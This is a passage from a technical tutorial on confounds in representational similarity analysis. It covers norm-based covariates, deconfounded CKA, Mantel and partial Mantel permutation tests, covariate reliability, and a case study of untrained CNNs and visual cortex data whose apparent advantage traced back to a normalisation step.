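$$d_X(i,j)=\beta_0+\beta_1A(i,j)+\beta_2B(i,j)+\dots+e_X(i,j)$$

Entering the covariates together is better than removing them one at a time. If covariates A and B correlate, removing B after A can make the residuals correlate with A again. In a joint regression, correlated covariates make the individual coefficients hard to interpret, but the residuals do not depend on how the regression divides the shared variance between them. However, each additional covariate can also absorb structure that the researcher wanted to keep, particularly with few items.

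An extreme version of multiple regression gives every item its own covariate, which is 1 for pairs that include the item and 0 otherwise. This removes any part of a pair's distance that is a sum of one value from each item, and the researcher doesn't have to know what the values represent. For squared Euclidean distances, correlating the residuals gives the same number as debiased linear CKA, which is −0.50 for X and Y. But the regression also removes similarity that comes from an item being unusual in both systems, even when that similarity is real, and it doesn't remove parts of the distance that depend on the difference or product of the two items' values.

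### Sum form or difference form

The choice of covariate can decide the result. When the covariate for X and Y is the squared difference (n_i − n_j)² instead of the sum, the correlation falls only from +0.86 to +0.77, and a researcher would probably report that X and Y still agree after controlling for norm.

The two forms are related by

$$n_i^2+n_j^2=(n_i-n_j)^2+2n_in_j$$

The difference form leaves out the product 2n_i n_j, which both systems share. This matters most for items 3 and 4, whose norms are 4 and 8. The sum of their squares is 80, but their squared difference is only 16. The regression on differences predicts a distance of about 33 in X and 36 in Y. The actual values are 48 and 80, so both residuals are large and positive. This pair accounts for 72% of the remaining covariance.

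Neither form is right for every arrangement. Each row of the table below describes two systems that share one number per item and conflict in everything else. The conflicting parts alone would correlate at −0.50, so a good correction should give a value near that.

| What the systems share | Distance | No correction | Sum form | Difference form | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of 1, 2, 4 and 8 | Squared Euclidean | 0.86 | −0.54 | 0.77 | −0.78 |
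| Cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 with a common direction | Cosine | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.45 | −0.28 |
| Positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line | Squared Euclidean | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

The covariates in the second row are 2 − g_i − g_j and |g_i − g_j|, where g_i is the cosine between item i and the common direction. In the third row, each item also has a component of length 1 perpendicular to the line, and these components conflict in the same way as the directions of X and Y.

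The sum form is right when directions are nearly perpendicular, and it works fairly well for cosine distance when the items contain different amounts of a common direction. When items lie along a line, the difference form is right, because the sum form leaves the agreement at 1.00 even though the systems share only the items' positions along the line.

Removing the wrong form can even increase the apparent agreement. In the second row, the difference form correlates at 0.78 with the distances in one system and at −0.14 with those in the other. Removing it takes out a part of the distances that differed between the systems, so the correlation rises from 0.17 to 0.45.

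Researchers should therefore report the correlation after removing each form separately and after removing both. If the correlation survives only the removal of the difference form, norms or a common direction probably explain it. If it survives only the removal of the sum form, the items probably vary along a line. It is more credible if it survives all three corrections. Removing both forms eliminates the false agreement in every row of the table, but with six pairs this leaves only three degrees of freedom, so only the sign of the remaining correlation is informative.

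### Regressing out the similarity of the inputs

A covariate can come from the inputs instead of the norms. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that two networks can look alike simply because both received the same images. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in early layers, even in a network with random weights.

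Their method uses one covariate for both networks. Let K be a network's table of inner products between items, and K⁰ the same table computed from the raw inputs, such as pixels. The corrected table is

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

Each network has its own coefficient α̂. Deconfounded CKA (dCKA) is CKA computed from the two corrected tables. Deconfounded RSA (dRSA) is the Spearman correlation between the residuals when squared Euclidean distances replace the inner products.

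The regression has no intercept. This doesn't matter for CKA if activations and inputs are centred, because the entries of each table then sum to zero. Distances do not sum to zero, so in the RSA version the residuals can still correlate with the covariate.

The method assumes that input similarity has a linear effect and the rest of K adds to this effect independently. As a check, the team added squares and higher powers of the input similarity to the regression for an 18-layer image classifier. These terms explained little more, though they helped slightly in the deepest layers.

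CKA needs a further step. A table of inner products has no negative eigenvalues, but a corrected table can have them. The team splits dK into its eigenvectors Q and eigenvalues Λ, replaces the negative eigenvalues with zero to get Λ₊, and rescales:

$$d\tilde K=\rho^2Q\Lambda_+Q^\top,\qquad \rho=\frac{|\operatorname{tr}\Lambda|}{|\operatorname{tr}\Lambda_+|}$$

The factor ρ² doesn't affect dCKA, which ignores overall scale, but dropping the negative eigenvalues does, because it puts back part of the covariate. Suppose K has 4 and 3 on its diagonal, K⁰ has 1 and 2, and all other entries are 0. Then α̂ is 2 and dK has 2 and −1 on its diagonal, so its cosine with K⁰ is 0. After the repair, the diagonal is 0.5 and 0, and the cosine is 0.45. Some of the covariate returns whenever the corrected table and K⁰ share directions. The RSA version avoids this problem because it skips the repair.

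The correction made a large difference in early layers. Before the correction, CKA between the first layers of two networks with heavily randomised weights was 0.99 on 20 images, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

Cui and colleagues then tested whether each measure could distinguish trained pairs from random ones. They compared an image classifier with 50 others trained on a different set of images, and counted how many pairs scored above the 95% range for random networks, which they made by either adding noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, CKA identified none of the trained pairs against the noisy networks and 28% against the shuffled ones. dCKA identified all the trained pairs in both cases, but from the fifth block on it identified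 at most 4%.

The benefit also varied between tasks. When the team fine-tuned a language model on different languages, they expected it to change more for languages that differed more from English. CKA's rank correlation with language similarity was −0.36, and dCKA's was 0.92. But when they used the two measures to predict which classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

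To improve the results in deeper layers, the team tried using the previous layer's similarities as the covariate. Averaged over all blocks, this raised the share of trained pairs that dRSA identified from about 25% to between 38% and 45%. They point out that this method also discards what the network computed in all earlier layers.

Whether input similarity is a confound depends on the question. It reveals little about what two networks have learned, but it is a real property of both. Removing it also may not protect against a radial confound. The diagonal of K⁰ contains each input's squared distance from the average input, so the regression can remove differences in norm that follow from the pixels. It will not remove shared differences in norm that arise inside the networks and have no linear relation to pixel similarity.

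### A confound that this regression cannot remove

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) proves that Cui's regression does not fix another problem. In the paper's simplest case, four neurons each respond most strongly to one preferred direction on a circle, and these directions are spaced 90° apart. Rotating all four by the same angle φ loses no information, because a linear readout can still recover every stimulus exactly.

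The geometry still changes. For two stimuli 90° apart, the inner product of their activation vectors is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°. On four evenly spaced stimuli, the CKA between these two equivalent codes is only 0.82. This effect is the opposite of a radial confound because it makes systems with the same function look different.

The proof compares the coefficients for two values of φ. If the stimuli are spread evenly around the circle and K⁰ depends only on the angle between them, turning the code does not change its average product with K⁰. The coefficient α̂ is therefore the same for both codes, and the regression subtracts the same table from each:

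$$(K_\varphi-\hat\alpha K^0)-(K_{\varphi'}-\hat\alpha K^0)=K_\varphi-K_{\varphi'}$$

The difference between the codes is exactly the same as before. The proof applies before negative eigenvalues are repaired and assumes the researcher has measured all possible stimuli. Covariates built from norms would not help either, because every activation vector in the four-neuron code has length 1.

The effect also appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated versions of one handwritten character. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, CKA was lower the further apart two networks were in φ (r = −0.91), but φ had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images. More neurons reduce the problem if each still responds to half the circle. The cosine between two stimuli 90° apart then varies with φ by 0.5 for 4 neurons,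 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Training can undo this benefit, because in some networks only four neurons stayed active or many neurons ended up with the same preferred direction.

### Correcting vectors or correcting matrices

When vectors are available, a researcher can remove the radial coordinate from either the vectors or the distances. For X and Y the two approaches nearly agree. Unit normalisation followed by cosine distance gives −0.50, and regressing squared distances on the sum form gives −0.54. They still measure slightly different things, because the regression leaves the term −2n_i n_j cos θ_ij, which gives long vectors more weight.

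Projecting the common direction out of the vectors and controlling for it with a covariate can give different results when the covariate has only approximately the right form. In the second row of the table above, projection gives −0.50, but the sum form of the covariate gives −0.33. The exact form, 1 − g_i g_j, also gives −0.50, so it is the better choice when the cosines with the common direction vary widely.

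The disagreement is larger when norms follow a real grouping. Suppose that in both systems animals point in similar directions, as do tools, and all animals have norm 10 and all tools norm 5. The difference form is then 0 within each group and 25 between groups, which matches the grouping. Regressing it out therefore removes the shared categories along with the norms, whereas normalising the vectors equalises the norms and keeps the categories. The opposite problem can occur if a researcher projects out a direction that carries meaning, which deletes everything along it.

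Residuals can also be negative and need not behave like distances, so a researcher cannot use them to map the items or list each item's nearest neighbours. Corrected vectors allow both. Correcting the vectors is therefore usually better when the anchor is known, while regression is useful as a check or when one side has no vectors.

Leutenegger applied both corrections to the same brain scans. An untrained image-recognition network matched the visual cortex slightly better than a trained one, by 0.030 in the RSA correlation. Removing the common direction from the vectors brought the difference to −0.002, and partial RSA brought it to +0.004. The results of the two corrections differed more for the effect of image size. The untrained network's advantage was 0.031 greater when the networks received images 224 pixels wide instead of 32. Correcting the vectors reduced this increase to 0.000,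 but partial RSA reduced it only to 0.017.

That partial RSA used the difference form, so the gap between the two corrections may reflect the choice of covariate more than the choice to correct vectors or matrices. In a second set of scans, the advantage was 0.116 before correction, 0.048 after correction with the difference form, and −0.009 after correction with the sum form.

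## Testing whether the remaining agreement is real

Two distance matrices usually still correlate somewhat after correction. The standard significance test for a correlation cannot show whether this is due to chance, because it assumes independent observations and distances that share an item are not independent. The resulting p-values are far too small.

### Why pairs are not independent

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled what draws visitors around a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. They measured how strongly each pair of exhibits interacted in the fitted model, then checked whether visitors who came close to one exhibit of a strongly interacting pair also came close to the other. In the best-fitting model, the correlation over pairs was 0.52. The 13 exhibits make 78 pairs, but these pairs are not independent because each exhibit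 belongs to 12 of them. The standard test, which treats the pairs as 78 separate observations, gave p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. A test that allows for the overlap gave p = 0.0026, 2,000 times larger.

Each of the 78 pairs in the gallery shares an exhibit with 22 others, so one unusual exhibit affects many values at once. *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* likewise notes that if one person is an outlier, so is that person's whole row and column.

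A radial coordinate is an extreme case. Suppose each distance is just the sum of one value per item, a_i + a_j in one system and b_i + b_j in the other. If both sets of values have mean zero, then

$$\sum_{i<j}(a_i+a_j)(b_i+b_j)=(n-2)\sum_i a_ib_i$$

The variances contain the same factor n − 2, so it cancels, and the correlation over pairs equals the correlation between a and b over items. The 78 distances then hold no more information than 13 values. A correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 3 in a million with 78 independent observations, but 0.08 with 13. For 5,000 words, which make 12.5 million pairs, even a correlation of 0.001 would be statistically significant under the standard test.

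### The Mantel test

The usual solution is a permutation test that Nathan Mantel published in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. It has four steps:

1. Correlate the two distance matrices to get r_obs.
2. Shuffle the item labels in one matrix, moving each item's row and column together.
3. Correlate the matrices again, and repeat the shuffle K times to get r_1 to r_K.
4. Compute the p-value from the share of shuffles that match or beat the real correlation:

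$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\ r_k\ge r_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{1+K}$$

Moving rows and columns together keeps each matrix's internal structure. An item that is far from all the others stays that way, but the test now compares it with a different item in the second system. Shuffling the 78 distances individually would destroy this structure and bring back the false assumption that the distances are independent.

The four-item systems X and Y, which share norms but conflict in direction, show how the standard test and the Mantel test can differ. Their squared distances correlate at 0.86, for which the standard one-sided test gives p = 0.015. Four items have only 24 orderings, so one can try them all. The six that match item 4 with itself give a correlation at least as high as the real one, and no others do, so the Mantel p-value is 6/24, or 0.25. Item 4 has by far the longest vector in both systems, which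 makes its three distances the largest of the six in each, and the high correlation comes mostly from this one shared feature. With so few items no result could be convincing, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

The Mantel test corrects only for the overlap between pairs of exhibits. Rusu and his co-authors point out that each visitor also contributes to many pairs, and that shuffling exhibits doesn't correct for this.

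### Adding covariates

A partial Mantel test applies the same shuffle to the correlation that remains after controlling for one or more covariates. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use it in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* to test whether the geometry of an image classifier's last layer predicts which out-of-distribution detectors work best for it. These detectors flag images unlike those the classifier learned from, and the best detector varies from one classifier to another.

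One matrix held the distances between pairs of trained classifiers on eight standardised measures of geometry, such as how tightly the activations for each class cluster. The other held one minus the Spearman correlation between their rankings of about 22 detectors. The two matrices correlated at 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the type of classifier.

Both could simply reflect how far training had converged, since longer training tightens the clusters and may also favour certain detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier had no direct measure of convergence, so they used two stand-ins: the classifier's performance on ordinary test images, and which of four datasets it had learned from. They converted all the matrices to ranks, regressed the geometry and ranking matrices on the covariates, and ran the Mantel test on the residuals with 9,999 shuffles. These are the correlations for three ways of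 training a convolutional network and for a fine-tuned vision transformer:

| Classifier | No control | Test performance | Dataset | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| DeVries | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.37 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Vision transformer | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

All the correlations except −0.08 are significant. Deep Gamblers shows that adding a covariate can raise a partial correlation as well as lower it. The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for the dataset and returned when they also controlled for test performance. Anyone who tries several sets of covariates and reports only one could therefore report either an association or none, so it is best to choose the set before seeing the results.

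Learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, varied only among the vision transformer classifiers. When the researchers controlled for it along with performance and dataset, the correlation for these classifiers fell to 0.09 (p = 0.14). They warn that a partial Mantel test controls only for the covariates it is given, so it cannot show that geometry causes the rankings.

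### What to shuffle

The simplest partial Mantel test shuffles one of the original matrices and recomputes the partial correlation each time. According to *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013), the R packages ecodist and vegan do this. But the shuffle also breaks the matrix's relation to the covariate, so the shuffled data no longer contain the confound. The ecologist Pierre Legendre compared four ways of shuffling in 2000. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) reports that he found shuffling an original matrix can produce too many false positives when some distances are outliers, though skewed distances should not cause trouble.

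Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007), in *Sensitivity of MRQAP tests to collinearity and autocorrelation conditions*, proposed *double semi-partialling*, which shuffles residuals instead. To test whether the distances in X predict those in Y beyond a covariate A, the method regresses X's distances on A, shuffles the residuals by item, and then regresses Y's distances on both the shuffled residuals and A. The second regression includes A because the shuffled residuals correlate with it by chance. If A predicts a share R² of the shuffled residuals' variance, leaving A out makes the shuffled correlation too small by a factor of √(1 − R²), so the real correlation looks more exceptional than it is.

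Dekker and colleagues compared five methods on simulated data and found that double semi-partialling and the Freedman–Lane method were the two most robust. The Freedman–Lane method shuffles the residuals of Y's distances and adds them back to the values that A predicts. All five methods worked better with a pivotal statistic, one whose distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on unknown quantities. A t-value is therefore a better choice than a raw regression coefficient.

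But all five performed worse when the data were extremely skewed and the covariate also created a strong spurious association. A radial confound caused by a few very long vectors meets both conditions. In that case, the test is worth repeating on ranks, and again without the longest items.

### The dispute over Mantel tests

Shuffling is valid only if the items are *exchangeable*, meaning that under the null hypothesis every assignment of values to items is equally likely. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated two unrelated variables at 50 places on a map. Each varied smoothly, so nearby places had similar values and the places were not exchangeable. A valid test at the 5% level should find a relation in 5% of such datasets. With the smoothest variables, Mantel tests found one in 25% to 40%, and in up to 55% when there were 200 places.

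Adding geographic distance as a covariate did not solve the problem, and Legendre's four ways of shuffling all gave the same results. In a more realistic simulation that used actual elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon, the partial test still had an error rate of 27.5%.

The test fails because shuffling a variable destroys its smoothness along with any relation to the other variable. Two smooth variables can line up by accident over large parts of a map, but a smooth variable and a scrambled one rarely do, so the shuffled correlations spread too little. Where the partial test performed worst, the partial correlations averaged only 0.005, so the problem was that the test underestimated how far from zero they could fall by chance, not that they were biased upward. Controlling for geographic distance left most of the smooth variation in place because a straight-line regression cannot capture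 it. The partial test did work when the only spatial pattern was a linear trend.

Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin defended the tests in a 2010 review. They reported correct error rates in simulations, but advised using Mantel tests only for hypotheses that can be stated solely in terms of distances. Guillot and Rousset reply that the simulated data probably had no spatial pattern, or one on a scale much smaller than the map. They also object that distances always come from values at individual places, so the advice does not identify when the test is valid. Legendre, Fortin and colleagues returned to the question in 2015, and *Approaches to biological species delimitation* still calls the evidence mixed.

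Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for words or images drawn independently from a large pool, so this criticism matters little for them. It matters when items are related, such as sentences from the same document, paraphrases of one prompt, or fine-tuned copies of one model. If 200 sentences come from ten documents and sentences within a document are nearly alike, they hold little more information than ten items. Shuffling them individually would make the agreement look far more certain than it is. One can instead average within documents or shuffle whole documents.

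Shuffling only within families tests whether the systems agree about anything finer than the families. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this test in a follow-up analysis of 27 pairs of classifier groups that differed only in whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Differences in geometry correlated at 0.40 with differences in the best detectors. But when they shuffled within each dataset, the p-value was 0.94, so the correlation came from differences between datasets. For pairs that differed only in training method, the correlations were 0.61 without dropout and 0.49 with it, and both remained significant under the within-dataset shuffle.

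Guillot and Rousset's point about straight-line regression also applies to activations. A covariate with the wrong functional form leaves part of the radial structure in the residuals, and that part will appear as agreement in a partial Mantel test. Controlling X and Y for the difference in norms left a correlation of 0.77. With more items in the same pattern, that correlation would be highly significant even though it is due to the norms.

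### When the covariate is noisy

Even a covariate of the right form leaves part of the confound behind if it contains measurement error, as noted earlier. How much it leaves depends on its *reliability*, ρ, the share of its variance that reflects the confound instead of noise. If two matrices each correlate at c with the confound and share nothing else, the covariate correlates at c√ρ with each of them, and the partial correlation is

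$$r_{XY\cdot A}=\frac{c^2(1-\rho)}{1-\rho c^2}$$

This is zero only if ρ is 1. For c = 0.9 and c = 0.7 it gives these values:

| Reliability of the covariate | Partial correlation, c = 0.9 (0.81 before control) | Partial correlation, c = 0.7 (0.49 before control) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Psychologists usually accept a reliability of 0.8 as good, but the stronger the confound, the more precisely one has to measure it.

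Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather, to illustrate the problem. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the link between ice cream and drowning was still statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for these ratings.

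False positives become more frequent with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect any confounding the covariate did not remove. With a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate an error rate of 9% for 300 observations, 16% for 3,000 and 25% for 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger samples. A permutation test does not help, since the leftover correlation really is in the data.

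This problem arises when the covariate is a proxy for something else, such as a rated property of the items, or when the anchor is estimated from limited data, such as a default persona's activation averaged over a few prompts. It does not arise for norms computed from the same vectors as the distances, because any noise in the vectors affects both.

The most direct remedy is to estimate the anchor from more data. If the errors are independent, m times as much data raises the reliability from ρ to mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Raising the reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 takes about five times as much data, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 takes about 25 times as much.

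One can estimate the covariate's reliability by splitting the anchor data in half, building a covariate matrix from each half, and correlating the two matrices. If they correlate at h, the reliability with all the data is about 2h / (1 + h), so a correlation of 0.67 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.80. Correlating only the radial coordinates can overstate the reliability. If normally distributed coordinates correlate at 0.8 between halves, their pairwise sums also correlate at 0.8, but their squared pairwise differences correlate at only 0.64.

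The estimated reliability then allows a correction:

$$r_{\mathrm{corrected}}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XA}\,r_{YA}/\rho}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XA}^2/\rho)(1-r_{YA}^2/\rho)}}$$

In the example with c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.80, this correctly gives 0. But a small error in the estimate of ρ changes the result a lot. An estimate of 0.85 gives +0.20, and one of 0.75 gives −0.40. Reporting the reliability at which the corrected correlation reaches zero is therefore safer. That reliability is r_XA r_YA / r_XY, or 0.80 here. The matrices share something beyond the confound only if the covariate's true reliability is higher. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and the associations together, but these models also depend on assumptions about the error.

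### Choosing the null hypothesis

The ordinary Mantel test checks for any kind of agreement between two systems about the items, so shared norms are enough to produce a positive result. In the earlier example, shared norms that varied by only 5% produced a correlation of 0.95 between systems with unrelated directions. With 50 items, almost no reordering would produce a correlation close to 0.95, so 9,999 shuffles would give p = 0.0001.

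A test for agreement beyond the radial coordinate needs shuffled data that share that coordinate too. This means keeping each item's norm in place and shuffling only the directions, as in the surrogate check described earlier, then computing the p-value with Mantel's formula. In the 50-item example, the real score is now typical of the shuffled scores, and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For X and Y, every combination of shuffled directions scores at least as high as the real one, so p is 1. If one side of the comparison is a matrix of behaviour without vectors, you can shuffle only the model's directions.

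*A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* also concludes that null models that keep more features of the original data generally produce fewer false findings. However, a test can't detect agreement that its null model already preserves. For example, shuffling directions only within categories, such as animals and tools, tests for agreement within each category but not for agreement about the categories themselves.

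Shuffling directions also assumes that an item's direction does not depend on its norm. In the image classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues studied, however, the longest vectors pointed in similar directions. A full shuffle would break this link between norm and direction, so two systems that shared only this link could pass the test. Shuffling directions only among items of similar norm preserves most of the link.

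### Intervals, and results that are not significant

Researchers should report a confidence interval along with the p-value, because the p-value does not measure how large the remaining agreement is. They can get the interval from a bootstrap, which draws n items at random with replacement from the original n, recomputes the whole analysis, including the anchor and covariates, and repeats this many times. The bootstrap should draw items rather than pairs, because drawing pairs would wrongly treat them as independent. Some items will appear more than once in a draw, and the distance between two copies of an item is zero in both systems, which creates artificial agreement. The analysis should leave out these pairs of copies, which make up one pair in n on average, or about 8% of pairs with 13 items.

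*Approaches to biological species delimitation* instead uses the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time. For each item i, it computes nr − (n − 1)r₍₋ᵢ₎, where r is the correlation over all n items and r₍₋ᵢ₎ is the correlation without item i. It then runs a t-test on these values. This avoids shuffling and shows whether the result depends on a single item.

A nonsignificant remaining correlation does not show that the systems share nothing else. An estimate of 0.10 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.35 is compatible with both no agreement and moderate agreement. Noise can also hide agreement, and removing a strong radial coordinate makes this more likely. Suppose 80% of the variance in each distance matrix is radial, 10% is other real structure and 10% is noise. Removing the radial part lowers the reliable share of the variance from 90% to 50%, so two systems with identical remaining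 structure would correlate at only 0.5.

For this reason, researchers compare a correlation with its *noise ceiling*, an estimate of how high it could be given the noise. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026) makes this comparison for brain recordings of people imagining movements. Different people's distance matrices correlated at 0.18 on average, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.31. To estimate the ceiling, the team correlated each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which gave 0.42. They then trained a network to make the matrices more alike. The gap between the correlation and the ceiling shrank by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell by 0.074 while the correlation fell less, from 0.153 to 0.135.

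A researcher has to estimate the ceiling for a corrected comparison from the corrected matrices, because the radial coordinate raises the ceiling of the uncorrected ones. To claim that no important agreement remains, the researcher should decide in advance on the smallest correlation that would matter, check that the ceiling is well above that value, and show that the whole interval lies below it.

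## A full case: untrained networks and the visual cortex

Several researchers have reported that untrained image-recognition networks, with random weights, match the brain's visual areas about as well as trained networks do. If so, the match comes more from a network's design than from what it learns. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, reported a result of this kind, but withdrew the main claim after finding that it depended on how he had normalised the brain data. His two preprints document a radial confound, from the original finding to the correction.

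### The claim

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) tested whether the way a network learns affects how closely it resembles the brain. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends error signals backwards through the network in a way that is implausible for real neurons. He trained copies of one small network with backpropagation and with three rules that are more brain-like, and kept an untrained copy as a baseline. The training set had 8,000 images, each 32 pixels wide, in ten categories. The copy trained with backpropagation, called the trained network below, classified 75% of new images correctly. The untrained copy classified 10% correctly, the same as guessing.

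The brain data came from THINGS, a public collection that includes fMRI scans of three people. The analysis used 720 images of different objects, which each participant saw once. It focused on V1, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

For each image, he averaged each of the 32 channels in the network's first block over the whole picture, giving a vector of 32 numbers. In the brain data, he standardised (z-scored) each voxel over all trials. He then ran RSA with correlation distances and Spearman's correlation, averaging over participants and five copies of each network. Images from the same scanning run can share noise, so he kept only the 210,205 of 258,840 pairs whose images came from different runs.

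The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. The advantage of +0.030 mentioned earlier comes from a repeat of the comparison in the later preprint, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.042.

The first preprint already gave reasons for caution. A single brightness value per image scored 0.054, as high as the untrained network's score. The advantage also depended on image size. At 32 pixels, the size used to train the networks, the difference was −0.001.

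### Thirty-six ways to run the comparison

In the November preprint, Leutenegger varied three choices. He left the network's units as they were, centred them over the images, scaled them by their standard deviations, or both centred and scaled them. He used correlation, cosine or Euclidean distance. He kept the original voxel values, or centred or z-scored them over the 720 images. These choices give 36 combinations, but only 28 are distinct because centring doesn't affect Euclidean distance.

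The untrained network was ahead in 5 of the 28, with an interval entirely above zero. It was behind in 9, with an interval entirely below zero, and the other 14 were inconclusive. Four of the five favourable analyses used Euclidean distance, and the fifth was the original one. These examples show how much each choice matters:

| Network units | Voxels | Distance | Untrained minus trained | 95% interval |
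|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original z-scores | Correlation | +0.030 | 0.018 to 0.042 |
| Unchanged | Centred over the images | Correlation | +0.005 | −0.003 to 0.012 |
| Standardised | Original z-scores | Correlation | −0.011 | −0.017 to −0.005 |
| Unchanged | Original z-scores | Cosine | +0.003 | −0.004 to 0.009 |
| Unchanged | Original z-scores | Euclidean | +0.023 | 0.004 to 0.041 |

All the analyses use the same images and participants, so the counts are not independent evidence. The intervals account for variation between images but not between people.

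Other results depended less on these choices. In the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, the trained network was ahead in all 36 combinations, and 20 of the intervals excluded zero. The problem in V1 also occurred with larger networks than this one. Leutenegger compared trained and untrained versions of six widely used networks, and for four of them, two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers, with intervals that excluded zero.

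### Tracing the advantage to a normalisation step

The three participants had also seen 100 test images, 12 times each, and the advantage was missing for these images. The smaller number of images did not explain this, because 97% of random subsets of 100 from the original 720 showed a larger advantage than the test images. Controlling for presentation order, or for the brightness of the preceding image, changed almost nothing. Controlling for each image's own brightness and contrast lowered the advantage only to +0.016.

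The cause was the z-scoring. Some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the image, so all the patterns share a *mean profile*. Z-scoring removes this profile if the voxel means come from the trials being analyzed. But Leutenegger had computed them over all 9,840 trials in the experiment, while each participant had seen the 720 images in a single session. A voxel's mean in one session can differ from its mean over the whole experiment, and that difference remained in all 720 patterns.

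Subtracting each voxel's session mean reduced the advantage from +0.030 to +0.005, while removing only the differences between runs within the session gave +0.035. Projecting the mean profile out of both the network and the brain vectors gave the −0.002 reported earlier, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.003. Projecting it out of only the network gave −0.001, and out of only the brain +0.006, so the advantage seems to depend on the profile being present in both. The profile part alone gave +0.012, but its interval, from −0.011 to 0.035, is too wide to show whether that part is sufficient to produce the advantage.

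If the profile causes the advantage, leaving it in should create an advantage where none existed. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) made this test possible. It contains scans of eight people, who all saw the same 515 images three times, spread over 30 sessions. Its standard procedure z-scores voxels within each session. With that normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Leutenegger recorded his prediction before downloading the unnormalised NSD responses, and it held in all eight people. The table gives the difference between the untrained and trained networks for single presentations of each image, with correlation distance and unchanged network units:

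| Images | Sessions they came from | No normalisation | Z-scored over all sessions | Z-scored within session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 720 images | 1 | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| THINGS, 100 test images | 12 | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD, 515 images | 30 | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

Z-scoring over all sessions left an advantage only for the images from a single session. The same step can therefore remove a common profile in one experiment and leave it in another, depending on when participants saw the images.

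### How amplitude favours the untrained network

Leutenegger defined an image's response amplitude, g, as the cosine between its pattern and the mean pattern. This is a radial coordinate with the mean profile as its anchor, so the matching covariate for images i and j is the sum form 2 − g_i − g_j. In the unnormalised NSD data, this covariate correlated with the brain's distance matrix at 0.88, so one number per image accounted for most of the order of the distances. After normalisation within sessions, the correlation fell to 0.07.

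The amplitude partly reflects the image's content. In the unnormalised data, it correlated at 0.26 with *contrast energy*, a measure of how strongly an image would drive detectors for edges and stripes.

The two networks predicted the brain's amplitudes almost equally well. The untrained network's amplitudes correlated with the brain's at 0.189 and the trained network's at 0.187, although Leutenegger had expected the untrained network to do better. The networks differed in how much amplitude shaped their distances. The sum form correlated with the untrained network's matrix at 0.56 and with the trained network's at 0.21.

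The product of three correlations introduced earlier estimates how much agreement a radial coordinate produces. It is 0.88 × 0.56 × 0.189, or about 0.09, for the untrained network and 0.88 × 0.21 × 0.187, or about 0.03, for the trained one. The untrained network should therefore score higher, although it is no better at predicting which images evoke strong responses. The estimated gap of 0.06 is only about half the actual gap, so these averages miss some of what amplitude contributes.

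The untrained network's distances depend more on amplitude because its units have a high average activation relative to how much they vary between images. In THINGS, squared averages made up 71% of the sum of squared averages and variances in the untrained network, and 64% in the trained one. Across the ten individual networks, the correlation between this share and the influence of amplitude was 0.88 in THINGS and 0.84 in NSD.

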